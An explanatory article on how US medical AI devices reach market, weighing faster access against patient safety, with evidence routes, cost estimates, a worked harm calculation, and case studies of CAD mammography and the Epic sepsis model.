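# Speed versus safety in bringing medical AI products to patients

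## What is a medical AI device, and what must its maker show before selling it?

A medical AI device is software, either alone or inside equipment, that uses artificial intelligence for a medical purpose and so falls under medical device law. Most of these devices analyse medical images, for instance by marking a suspected tumour on a mammogram. Others monitor heart rhythms or estimate a patient's risk of a disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, and makers of all but the lowest-risk devices generally have to submit evidence to the agency before selling them.

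Collecting that evidence takes money and time. Companies and governments want AI products to reach patients sooner and more cheaply, and many of their proposals would reduce testing before sale, postpone it until after sale, or exempt products from review. Supporters argue that patients go without useful tools while makers gather data, while critics warn that poorly tested tools could harm patients. Judging these proposals requires knowing what makers must show now.

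### Intended use

Whether software is a medical device depends more on its purpose than on its technology. The legal definition, given in FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, defines a device as an article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function by other than chemical means. It applies whether or not the product uses AI. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, a program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but if it also suggests a diagnosis, the FDA could regulate that function as a device. Makers therefore have to determine whether each function of their software counts as a device.

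Intent here means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling, not whatever the company would like to claim. According to FDA's *Step 1*, part of an online guide for software makers, their statements, the product's design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it can reveal this intent. A disclaimer in small print does not necessarily settle what the product is intended for. A narrower term, "indications for use", covers the disease and the patients the product is for.

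Congress has excluded some kinds of software from the definition, and for some products the FDA practises enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce a requirement that still applies. Developers can find it hard to tell where their product falls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Under an executive order, federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so recent FDA pages use both terms for the same products.

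### Risk classes and routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices carry the lowest risk, and most need no review before sale, but they must meet general controls, which are basic rules on matters such as labelling and registration. Class II devices carry moderate risk and usually must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Class III devices carry high risk because they sustain life, are very important for preventing impairment of health, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

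The class largely determines the route to market.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI devices on the FDA's list, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, where a similar device is already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device | 1,553 (96%) |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, without a comparison device | 40 (2.5%) |
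| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Independent proof of safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

In a 510(k) submission, the maker compares its product with a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market, rather than proving the product safe and effective on its own. The two are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and rely on the same technology. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' guide, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a device with different technology can still qualify if the difference raises no new kind of safety or effectiveness question. The new device must also be as safe and effective as the predicate, but nobody has to show that either device improves patients' health.

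The De Novo route is for devices with no comparable device already on the market. The FDA aims to decide these requests in 150 review days, against 90 for a 510(k). Once the agency grants a request, the new device can serve as a predicate, so the first maker has to prove more than later makers of similar devices, who can use the easier 510(k) route.

The FDA argues that matching review to risk serves speed as well as safety. According to its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, reviewing a device more heavily than its risk requires would add cost and delay for patients and draw staff away from high-risk and novel products.

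The counts in the table come from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), a tally of the FDA's public list. In September 2026 the list held 1,614 devices, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology and 154 were in cardiovascular medicine, the second-largest field. The FDA authorised 6 of the listed devices in 2015, 80 in 2019 and 335 in 2025. Mesko found no listed device that uses generative AI, which produces new text or images.

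These figures are approximate. FDA staff build the list mainly by searching public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is not comprehensive. The list also lags behind FDA's decisions. IntuitionLabs found that the latest decision in the September update dated from 29 June.

### One imaging tool through a 510(k)

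Suppose a small company has built software that analyses CT scans of the head and moves any scan with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company and its results are fictional, but the review steps and deadlines are real and come mostly from FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*.

The company starts by writing down the software's intended use, which is to help radiologists decide which scans to look at first. If the company had wanted to claim that the software can rule out bleeding without a radiologist, the software would have had a different intended use from the triage tools already on sale, and the company could not have used them as predicates.

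Next it picks a predicate. This can be almost any legally marketed device that does not need PMA, though makers usually choose a recently cleared one, according to an older FDA page. Our company finds a rival's triage tool for the same kind of scan. The rival may have won clearance by comparing its tool with an earlier product, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with another. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, object that later devices in such chains inherit gaps in evidence, because many predicates lack rigorous clinical validation themselves. The rules also allow a maker to cite a predicate whose manufacturer has voluntarily recalled it, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

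The FDA replies that it can and does bar bad devices from serving as predicates. It has barred 1,758 since 1976, 1,477 of them since 2012. It also says that most device types in the 510(k) programme rely on technology with a long record of use without safety concerns. That argument fits AI software less well, because about 86% of the AI devices on the list were authorised since the start of 2020, by IntuitionLabs' year-by-year count.

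Before filing, the company can choose to request a meeting with the FDA to get comments on its plans. The agency aims to send written feedback within 70 days of the request or five days before the meeting, whichever comes first, according to National Institutes of Health guidance for inventors (NIH, 2023).

To test performance, the company then gathers 400 archived scans from several hospitals, 100 with bleeding and 300 without, and has experienced radiologists determine the correct answer for each. It runs the software on all of them and compares the results with the predicate's published figures. It also documents how it built and checked the code. The submission need not include a clinical trial, but it is likely to be long, since the average 510(k) submission now runs to more than 1,000 pages, more than twice the 2009 average.

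The company files through an electronic template and pays a fee. The FDA assigns the file a number beginning with K and the year, and checks it for missing parts. A lead reviewer then reviews the content and should contact the company within 60 calendar days of receipt. The reviewer and the company settle small questions by phone and email without pausing the review. For larger questions, the reviewer sends an additional information request, which FDA staff call an "AI request", and puts the file on hold.

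In our case, the reviewer wants to know why so few of the scans came from older scanners. The company has 180 days to answer every point in full, with no extension. It can first ask the FDA for an opinion on a planned answer, and NIH's *Additional Information Requests* (2024) advises doing so promptly because time is limited. If a complete reply does not arrive in time, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn and the company has to start again with a new one.

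The FDA aims to decide within 90 "FDA days", which exclude time on hold, so a company can wait much longer than 90 days. Suppose the FDA requests more information on day 58, the company takes 120 days to collect more scans and reply, and the decision follows 30 days later. The company has waited 208 days, but the FDA has met its goal because only 88 of them count. IntuitionLabs puts the median time from submission to clearance at 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025.

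In its decision letter, the FDA finds the tool either "substantially equivalent" or "not substantially equivalent". A substantially equivalent tool is cleared, and the company may sell it. The FDA then publishes the indications for use and a short summary or statement, but the summaries leave out most of what makers submit.

After the sale, the company must still report serious problems to the FDA. It must also make a new submission for a significant change to the software, unless the agency has authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which sets out future updates in advance.

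### What each kind of test can show

Clinical validation means testing, on patients or patient data, whether a device performs as its maker claims. The fictional company's test on archived scans was a standalone accuracy test, which compares the software's output with known answers, without a clinician's involvement. Such tests are cheap and quick, and other people can repeat them. The usual results are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it doesn't flag.

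Suppose the software caught 90 of the 100 bleeds and correctly passed 270 of the 300 clear scans, so its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. With only 100 bleeds in the set, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A bigger problem is that a quarter of the test scans showed bleeding, whereas in a busy hospital the share might be 2%. Out of 1,000 hospital scans, 20 would show bleeding and the software would catch 18, but it would also raise 98 false alarms among the other 980. Fewer than one in six alarms would be correct, compared with three in four in the test, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity can also fall when the patients or scanners differ from those in the archive.

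A reader study tests how clinicians perform with the AI. In the common multi-reader multi-case design, several radiologists read the same scans with and without it, often some weeks apart so that they forget the cases. This shows whether the tool improves their performance, which a standalone test cannot, because a radiologist may ignore a correct alarm or trust a wrong one. But the setting is artificial. The readers know that no patient depends on their answers, the scans usually contain far more disease than a radiologist would see in a normal day's work, and the study ends before habits such as over-reliance have time to form.

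Both designs normally use past records, which makes them retrospective. A prospective study follows new cases as they arrive, with the hospital's actual scanners, patients and interruptions, so it can reveal problems that don't show up in tidy archived records. Without a comparison group, however, it cannot show that the tool caused an improvement. If bleeds are treated faster after the tool is installed, the reason may be that the hospital hired more staff that year.

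Randomised trials deal with this by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the AI, so that the groups, on average, differ only in that. These trials provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but they are slow and expensive, and the maker may have updated its software before the results are in.

Even when a trial is well designed, its value depends on what it measures. Abulibdeh and colleagues separate accuracy from process measures, such as time saved, and from outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, disability or quality of life. For the bleeding detector, these would be the share of bleeds it flags, the minutes until a radiologist looks at the scan, and the number of patients who survive without disability. Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the next, since opening a scan ten minutes earlier may not help the patient if the surgeon is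 still an hour away.

Public records contain little of the stronger evidence. Windecker and colleagues reviewed FDA documents for 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. The documents described a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218, and did not mention whether there had been one for the remaining 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised; the documents did not give a design for the other 259. Fewer than a third of the studies had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter had results by age group.

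Given how much the summaries omit, some of the missing evidence will exist but be unpublished. Some devices may also not need patient studies. For example, engineers can check software that removes noise from images largely on test objects. Still, a hospital choosing a product can rely only on the public record.

Evidence on patient outcomes is rarer still. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial, and only three of those trials had a patient outcome as their main measure. Three is best taken as a minimum, because the team could easily have missed trials that hospitals ran after clearance. They found trials mainly through registration links in the FDA's own summaries, supplemented by an automated literature search. Even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still lack such a trial.

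### Reports and recalls after the sale

Once a device is on the market, the FDA learns of problems mostly through adverse event reports. Chen (2026) explains in an industry guide that federal law requires makers to report deaths and serious injuries involving their devices, and malfunctions that could lead to either. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system would replace MAUDE by the end of May, but July's MAUDE data were still coming out in August, when the news service The Capitol Forum published *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026).

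Such reports can alert the agency to a pattern. They cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody records how many times clinicians used the device without incident. Nor does a report prove that the device was at fault. Many events are also not properly reported. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, described research on medical devices in general that found "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" filings had led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

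A recall is the removal or correction of a marketed device that breaks the rules or may be unsafe. For software, the correction is often an update, so a recalled program may stay in use. The FDA grades recalls by danger, and class I is the most serious grade, even though class I devices are the least risky. According to the FDA, fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices undergo a class I or II recall in a given year. At a steady 2% a year, a device on sale for ten years would have about an 18% chance of at least one such recall. The recall studies address whether AI devices with thinner evidence are recalled more often.

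### Three ways to go faster

A government that wants AI devices on the market sooner can change these requirements in three ways. It can require less evidence, for example by letting makers that already have a clearance sell similar products without filing again. It can require the evidence later, so patients use the product while its maker collects the data. Or it can require no review, by moving a product outside the legal definition of a device or by not enforcing the rules for it.

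## What does waiting for evidence cost, and how can that be set against the harm of a bad product?

The case for loosening these requirements starts with the burden they place on makers and patients. The financial burden is easier to measure, but few people have tried. When Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) set out to estimate the cost of developing therapeutic devices, they found only two earlier studies that had estimated the cost of any part of the PMA process.

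### What makers spend

Economists still use cost figures from Makower, Meer and Denend (2010). *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* surveyed 204 US device companies, most of them small and backed by venture capital, with a median of 33 employees. Taking a 510(k) device from concept to clearance cost about $31 million on average, including about $24 million for stages linked to the FDA. A PMA device cost about $94 million, including about $75 million for those stages. These totals exclude sales, marketing and the work of getting insurers to pay.

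Delay was expensive for start-ups, which had to pay staff before they had anything to sell. Each extra month cost a company more than $520,000 in the 510(k) process and more than $740,000 in the PMA process. Companies reported an average of ten months from first filing to 510(k) clearance, while the FDA reported about three. Part of the gap arises because the FDA restarts its count when a company withdraws a submission and files again. For PMA devices, companies reported that the process took 54 months from first contact with the FDA, compared with 11 months in Europe. The companies' products became available in the United States an average of two years later than in Europe, although some companies had chosen to sell in Europe first to raise money.

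These numbers are probably too high for a typical device. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists recruited the companies, and companies with a grievance had more reason to answer, although Makower and colleagues say that others did not take part because they feared retaliation from the FDA. Makower ran a device company and was a partner in a venture capital firm. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the survey's design.

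The kind of device matters even more. Makower and colleagues concede that their high totals suggest they mostly heard from companies with novel products that needed clinical data, which many 510(k) devices don't. A company would also save less than the $24 million if the FDA disappeared, because that figure includes clinical studies, some of which a careful company would run anyway, if only to persuade doctors to buy the product.

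AI software is much cheaper to get through review. The consultancy Innolitics (2026) estimates the full cost at about $1.65 million for an ordinary 510(k), $2.5 million for a De Novo request and $5 million for a PMA, including performance studies, consultants, testing and staff time. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions, and its figures are modelling assumptions about large programmes at listed companies, not recorded spending. The FDA's fee is a small part of the total, at roughly $25,000 for a 510(k) in fiscal 2025. Makers also pay an annual registration fee, which FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists as $11,423 for fiscal 2026. Much of the rest is labour. Innolitics separately estimates that a company's first 510(k) for AI software takes about 42 person-months of specialised work, and a De Novo request about 75.

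Even before adjusting for inflation, $1.65 million is about a fifteenth of Makower's $24 million, probably mainly because a company can test imaging software on archived scans without recruiting patients. So the complaint about cost is weaker for AI software than for the devices in the 2010 survey, but it would get stronger if regulators stopped accepting such tests alone and started asking for prospective studies or randomised trials.

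### Why the first device of its kind waits longest

Some makers face longer delays than others. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than the first follow-on device. An earlier version of the work, a chapter in the doctoral dissertation *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covered 847 devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. In contrast, the first drug for a disease tends to get through review slightly faster than later ones.

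Reviewers' need for time to understand a new technology does not seem to explain the delay. Stern tested this on heart devices, using the fact that the FDA sometimes gives a redesigned device a new product code although its reviewers already know the technology, as it did for some later implantable defibrillators. Being first in a new code still added five to seven months, while being first with the technology added no delay that Stern could measure.

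Whether anyone knows what the application should contain seems to matter more. The first drug-coated stents reached the FDA in 2002, but the agency did not publish its criteria for judging them until 2008, after five had been submitted. Across nine product categories for which the FDA issued such guidance, Stern found that devices that came after the guidance were approved about 40% faster, or 6.1 months sooner. The comparison is small, with 49 heart devices before the guidance and 15 after it, and reviewers had also gained experience by then, which may explain part of the improvement.

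Stern did not ask whether the extra months made devices safer. But if they came from confusion about what to submit, the FDA could remove them without accepting less evidence. Stern suggests, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, that companies and the agency should work out standards for a new technology well before anyone files an application. The same problem seems to affect medical software in Europe, where *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* (2024) found that a lack of regulatory knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market.

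Small companies have the most to lose from being first. Among makers of heart devices, financially constrained firms made up a 25% to 52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers. Small firms may hold back for other reasons too, but Stern put the cost of the delay that comes with being first at $6.7 million or more for a high-risk device, an estimate that relies on Makower's figure of $94 million.

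Some products may therefore never be developed. Makower and colleagues point out that about half of the device companies that were sold or went public at a known price fetched less than $100 million, which is roughly what it cost to get one PMA device approved. Investors may put their money elsewhere as a result. Time in review also uses up patent protection, because a patent's term runs from its filing date. Still, *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) notes that until recently the claim that delay reduces innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts.

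### Two ways to be wrong

Patients suffer when a regulator lets a harmful new product onto the market and also when it holds back a good one, but the second mistake is much harder to see.

Suppose the bleeding detector from the earlier example goes on sale and misses bleeds that a radiologist would have caught. Some of those patients or their families will find out and may sue. Doctors may file reports, and journalists can ask who cleared the software. If the detector works well but arrives a year late, a patient whose scan sat unread in the queue that year looks like every other patient whose scan sat unread, and nobody files a report about software the hospital didn't have. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for one more study.

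Patients can occasionally see what they are missing, usually because the product is sold abroad. Makower and colleagues describe Marti Conger, who had severe disc disease in her neck and travelled to England for an implant made 40 miles from her home in the United States. She paid with savings, gifts and loans. Critics of US review now claim a similar lag in radiology AI. Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the developer Harrison.ai has asked the FDA for an easier route.

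Stories like Conger's cannot show how common the mistake is, and attempts to collect cases have been selective, with each side choosing ones that suited it. *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), a report by the consultancy BCG, looked at recently approved devices and described what patients had lost during the wait, such as treatment choices and quality of life. But devices that eventually win approval are the ones most likely to be good. The FDA responded with 12 devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not, according to *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020). Four had caused significant harm, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness.

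The argument about invisible victims assumes that the delayed product was good, which nobody knows before the test. When a test stops a bad product, the patients it would have hurt don't know they were spared. The benefits of caution are therefore as hard to see as its costs, and counting only one of them is misleading.

### A worked example

The harm from delaying a good product and the harm from releasing a bad one can be compared in a single calculation. Suppose an AI tool is either good, preventing 20 serious harms a year, or bad, causing 60. A regulator considering the next five years can release it now or test it for a year first. For simplicity, the test is always right and harms nobody.

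Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that the tool is good. If the regulator tests first, patients get a good tool for four years and never get a bad one, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 20 × 4, or 72 harms prevented. If the regulator releases the tool at once, patients get a good tool for all five years, and the expected benefit rises to 0.9 × 20 × 5, or 90 harms prevented. But the regulator must then subtract 0.1 × 60, or 6 expected harms, for each year that a bad tool would stay in use before someone withdrew it.

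| Choice | 90% chance of being good | 70% chance of being good |
|---|---|---|
| Test for one year, then release only a good tool | 0.9 × 20 × 4 = 72 | 0.7 × 20 × 4 = 56 |
| Release now, withdraw a bad tool after one year | 90 − 6 = 84 | 70 − 18 = 52 |
| Release now, withdraw a bad tool after three years | 90 − 18 = 72 | 70 − 54 = 16 |
| Release now, never withdraw a bad tool | 90 − 30 = 60 | 70 − 90 = −20 |

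If a tool has a 90% chance of being good, immediate release does better than testing first as long as someone spots a bad tool within a year. The two options tie if that takes three years, and testing first does better if nobody ever notices. At a 70% chance, testing first does better, by 56 to 52, even if a bad tool is withdrawn after one year. If nobody withdraws a bad tool, early release at 70% leaves patients worse off on average than if the tool had never existed.

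Releasing a tool a year early has an expected benefit of 20 times the chance that the tool is good. The expected harm is 60 harms a year times the chance that the tool is bad, for as long as a bad tool would stay in use. If the tool has a 90% chance of being good, early release breaks even when a bad tool would stay in use for three years. At 70%, it breaks even at a little over nine months. So whether early release makes sense depends on how sure people are beforehand that the tool is good and how quickly they can detect harm.

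Well-founded confidence in a product and quick detection of its harms are both hard to achieve in medical AI. A maker that has worked on a product for years will tend to have more confidence in it than the evidence supports. Detection may be slow because a missed bleed looks much like the misses that happened before the software arrived, and adverse event reports cannot give a rate of harm. A harmful product could plausibly stay in use for three years before it is withdrawn.

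The length and quality of the test matter too. If a flawless test took three months instead of a year, testing first would prevent 0.9 × 20 × 4.75, or about 86 harms, which is more than even early release with a quick withdrawal would prevent. But if the one-year test lets through half of the bad tools and nobody catches them later, testing first at 90% prevents 60 harms instead of 72, the same as releasing the tool at once and never withdrawing it.

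### How much testing is best?

Real regulators can choose how much testing to require, and they have to estimate the probabilities themselves. Grennan and Town tried to estimate the best amount of testing from market data for 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. For these high-risk devices, Europe required makers to show that a stent was safe and performed as intended, whereas the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from a large randomised trial.

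The data came from a survey of 372 US hospitals and 416 in five European countries, which recorded the stents each hospital used every month and what it paid. In an average month, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later than in Europe, or 17 months later if they were coated with a drug. But American doctors had more evidence about the stents they implanted. About 86% of the stents sold in the United States had a published trial before they went on sale, compared with 20% in Europe, and the US trials typically had about 1,300 patients, compared with 280 in the European ones.

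Some European stents were going through US trials while already on sale in Europe, so Grennan and Town could see how European doctors responded as results came in. Use of those stents rose and became steadier over time, while use of the other stents did neither. The stents that makers entered for US trials looked better from the start, but doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups at first, which makes it more likely that the trials caused the later difference in use.

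Grennan and Town then built a model of the market. Doctors in it dislike uncertainty and choose the stent that they expect to serve a patient best. Every extra month of trials makes them surer of a stent's quality, keeps the stent off the market for a month, and costs its maker $1.6 million, a figure taken from the Makower survey. With the estimated values filled in, doctors' uncertainty after T extra months, measured as a variance, is roughly:

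1 ÷ (10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T)

The first number reflects how much stents vary in quality, the second what doctors learn from the tests Europe already required, and the third what they learn from each further month of US-style trials. Because T is in the denominator, doctors learn less from each month than from the one before. The dollar estimates follow the same pattern. When a doctor picks a stent that turns out worse than hoped, the patient loses some of the benefit. With European testing alone, that expected loss was about $560 per stent. A year of further trials cut it to $348, but a second year cut it only to $252.

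The costs of waiting don't shrink in the same way, so at some point another month of testing stops being worthwhile. For stents, Grennan and Town estimate that this point came 16 to 17 months beyond what Europe required, with a margin of error of several months, and they could not distinguish actual US policy from the best one. Moving from European rules to the best policy would have raised the total value of the market to patients and makers by about 4% to 6%. Europe tested too little, though it lost less than it might have because its doctors could read the results of American trials. Grennan and Town contrast this with Sam Peltzman's well-known 1973 study of US drug law, which concluded that requiring proof of effectiveness had done more harm than good.

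Testing can lead doctors to use a good product more, which complicates the trade-off between speed and safety. In the model, if stents had gone on sale untested, doctors would have used them in only about 12% of the patients examined for blocked arteries, compared with 24% after European testing. Careful doctors avoid untested products, so even good ones help fewer people. A company that skips a trial may get to market sooner and then find that hospitals won't buy its product.

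Grennan and Town also used their model to value learning after sale. They estimated that European doctors learned practically nothing about stent quality from ordinary use, because no system linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, the extra trials before sale would have been unnecessary and the market's value would have risen by 15% to 18%. This is the best argument for gathering evidence after sale instead of before, but the gain depends on someone collecting and analysing the data.

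### Why software may need a different answer

Grennan and Town's estimate of 16 extra months of trials is for stents and should not be applied directly to AI software. They warn against careless extrapolation, and their estimate changed considerably when they varied their assumptions. The best amount of extra testing fell to between zero and five months when they assumed half as much variation in quality between stents, and rose to 18 or 19 months when they assumed twice as much. When they assumed that trials taught doctors five times as much per month, it dropped to between nine and 12 months, but the benefit more than doubled. Nobody has published comparable estimates for medical AI.

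Some differences between software and stents favour a shorter wait for software. Archived scans can yield thousands of results in days, whereas most of the extra time in the US stent trials went on recruiting patients. A maker can also correct or switch off a faulty program remotely, while a surgeon can't easily remove a stent. In the worked example, this means a bad program could be out of use within weeks of somebody noticing the problem.

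Other differences point the opposite way. The 16 months came on top of European requirements that usually included at least a small clinical trial, whereas many AI devices reach the US market with no clinical study on the public record. A fast test on old scans measures only accuracy, while the stent trials tracked whether patients died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure. Success at one hospital is also weaker evidence of success at the next for an AI product than for a stent.

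The buyers also differ. Heart specialists who implant stents are a small group who follow the trials closely, and Grennan and Town assume that these specialists know about as much as the makers do. Grennan and Town caution that their results apply less well to products used by generalists. A family doctor using an AI tool to read skin photographs may not know how its maker tested it, and would be less able to avoid a poor one.

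Grennan and Town also took the supply of new stents as given and did not ask whether lighter rules would have encouraged companies to invent more of them. US experience with device types that moved to lighter review suggests that lighter rules do encourage invention, especially among small firms. If this effect is large for AI software too, the best amount of testing before sale would be lower than a model like theirs indicates.

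## How can an under-tested medical AI product hurt patients?

In the worked example, a bad tool causes an assumed 60 serious harms a year. When medical AI harms patients, it usually does so through what clinicians do, or fail to do, after seeing its output, so the damage can be hard to trace back to the software. A cheap test on archived records would reveal some of these problems, but others appear only once clinicians use the product in ordinary work.

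### Patients unlike the training data

An AI model learns patterns from past records, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. Windecker and colleagues distinguish population shifts (changes in who the patients are) from acquisition shifts (changes in the machines that produce the data). Both can happen within one hospital over time. The radiologists' society RSNA (2026) reports, without giving figures, that many practices find AI models perform worse than expected on their own patients.

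A good average can hide a bad result for one group. Suppose the bleeding detector from the earlier example catches 92% of bleeds on newer scanners and 72% on older ones. If nine in ten of the bleeds in the maker's test came from newer scanners, the overall detection rate is 90%. That rate is accurate, but the detector would miss more than a quarter of the bleeds at a hospital with only older scanners.

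A standalone accuracy test can catch this problem if the scans come from varied hospitals and the maker reports each group separately. The test also has to be big enough. With 100 bleeds in total, only ten would come from older scanners, and detecting only seven of those ten could easily be bad luck.

### Misses that leave no trace

When an AI tool overlooks a bleed, the screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient, so staff may not notice the failure as they usually would if a pump stopped working. RSNA calls such failures "silent". In a triage tool, they also cause delay because the overlooked scan waits behind every scan that the software flagged. In the earlier example, 98 of every 116 flagged scans were false alarms.

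Even when someone reports a miss, outsiders may be unable to tell what happened. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 16 reports to the FDA claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors, which doctors implant under the skin, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 cases, the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and no patient was harmed. It blamed some of the other reports on problems with displaying data. The AI is meant to reduce false alerts, but Medtronic acknowledges in its own literature that it can also misclassify true ones.

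Standalone tests are good at finding misses because the correct answers are already known. After the sale, a hospital has to look for misses itself, for example by having radiologists reread a sample of the scans that the software marked as clear.

### Clinicians who trust a wrong answer

Makers often point out that a clinician makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on whether the clinician keeps looking as carefully as before. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses one bleed in 20 and the software misses two in 20. If the radiologist still reads every scan with full attention, and the two tend to miss different bleeds, together they will miss about one in 200. A radiologist who relies on the software's all-clear will miss two in 20, twice as many as without the software.

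*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that radiologists can rely heavily on AI suggestions. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. No patient depended on these readings, so radiologists may be more careful at work, but they may also be more tired and rushed.

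A reader study can reveal this problem, especially if it includes enough wrong outputs to show how readers respond to them. Reliance may grow over months, so a hospital would also need to keep checking after installing the software. The FDA has argued that radiologists cannot reliably spot errors in such software.

### Mammography and the cost of false alarms

False alarms also hurt patients by causing worry, extra scans and sometimes surgery. Mammography has the longest record of this. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved the first system in 1998 through PMA, its strictest route. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began paying extra for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of screening mammograms for Medicare patients.

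Researchers published the large studies of how computer-aided detection (CAD) affects mammography in ordinary practice after its use had begun to spread. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that opposes exempting such software from review, cites two of them in its *Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices from FDA Regulation* (2026). The first, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007), followed 43 screening centres in three states from 1998 to 2002 and covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. Seven of the centres introduced CAD during the study.

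At those seven centres, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so about 30 more of every 1,000 women without cancer were called back for further tests. The biopsy rate rose by about 20%, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were so few cancers that the rise could have been due to chance. The centres were new to the software, and their radiologists might have learned to ignore its false marks with more experience.

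Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) partly answered that objection in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 130,000 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009, when the technology was more familiar. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among radiologists who worked both ways, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used CAD. They may have been falsely reassured when CAD marked nothing, although the study wasn't randomised and cannot prove this. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

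The software did mark many cancers, which is what tests on archived images measure. Those tests could not measure how radiologists would respond to its marks in routine screening, where only about four women in 1,000 have cancer and nearly all the marks are false. Because a reader study includes many cancers, it can make the burden of false alarms look small. Finding the problem required comparing ordinary practice with and without CAD in hundreds of thousands of women, because cancer is so rare in screening. The case also suggests that the strictest route to market does not always require the right kind of evidence.

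### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can cause organs to fail. Treatment works best when it starts early. Each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many US hospitals, released a model to warn clinicians of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it although the FDA had not cleared it.

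Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 of their own patients over 38,455 hospital stays, as HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported. They measured its AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight alerts was correct.

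Part of the gap probably came from how Epic had built and tested the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points to the model's use of antibiotic orders as a warning sign of sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had worked out what was wrong. A rise that late makes the model look more accurate but doesn't help the patient.

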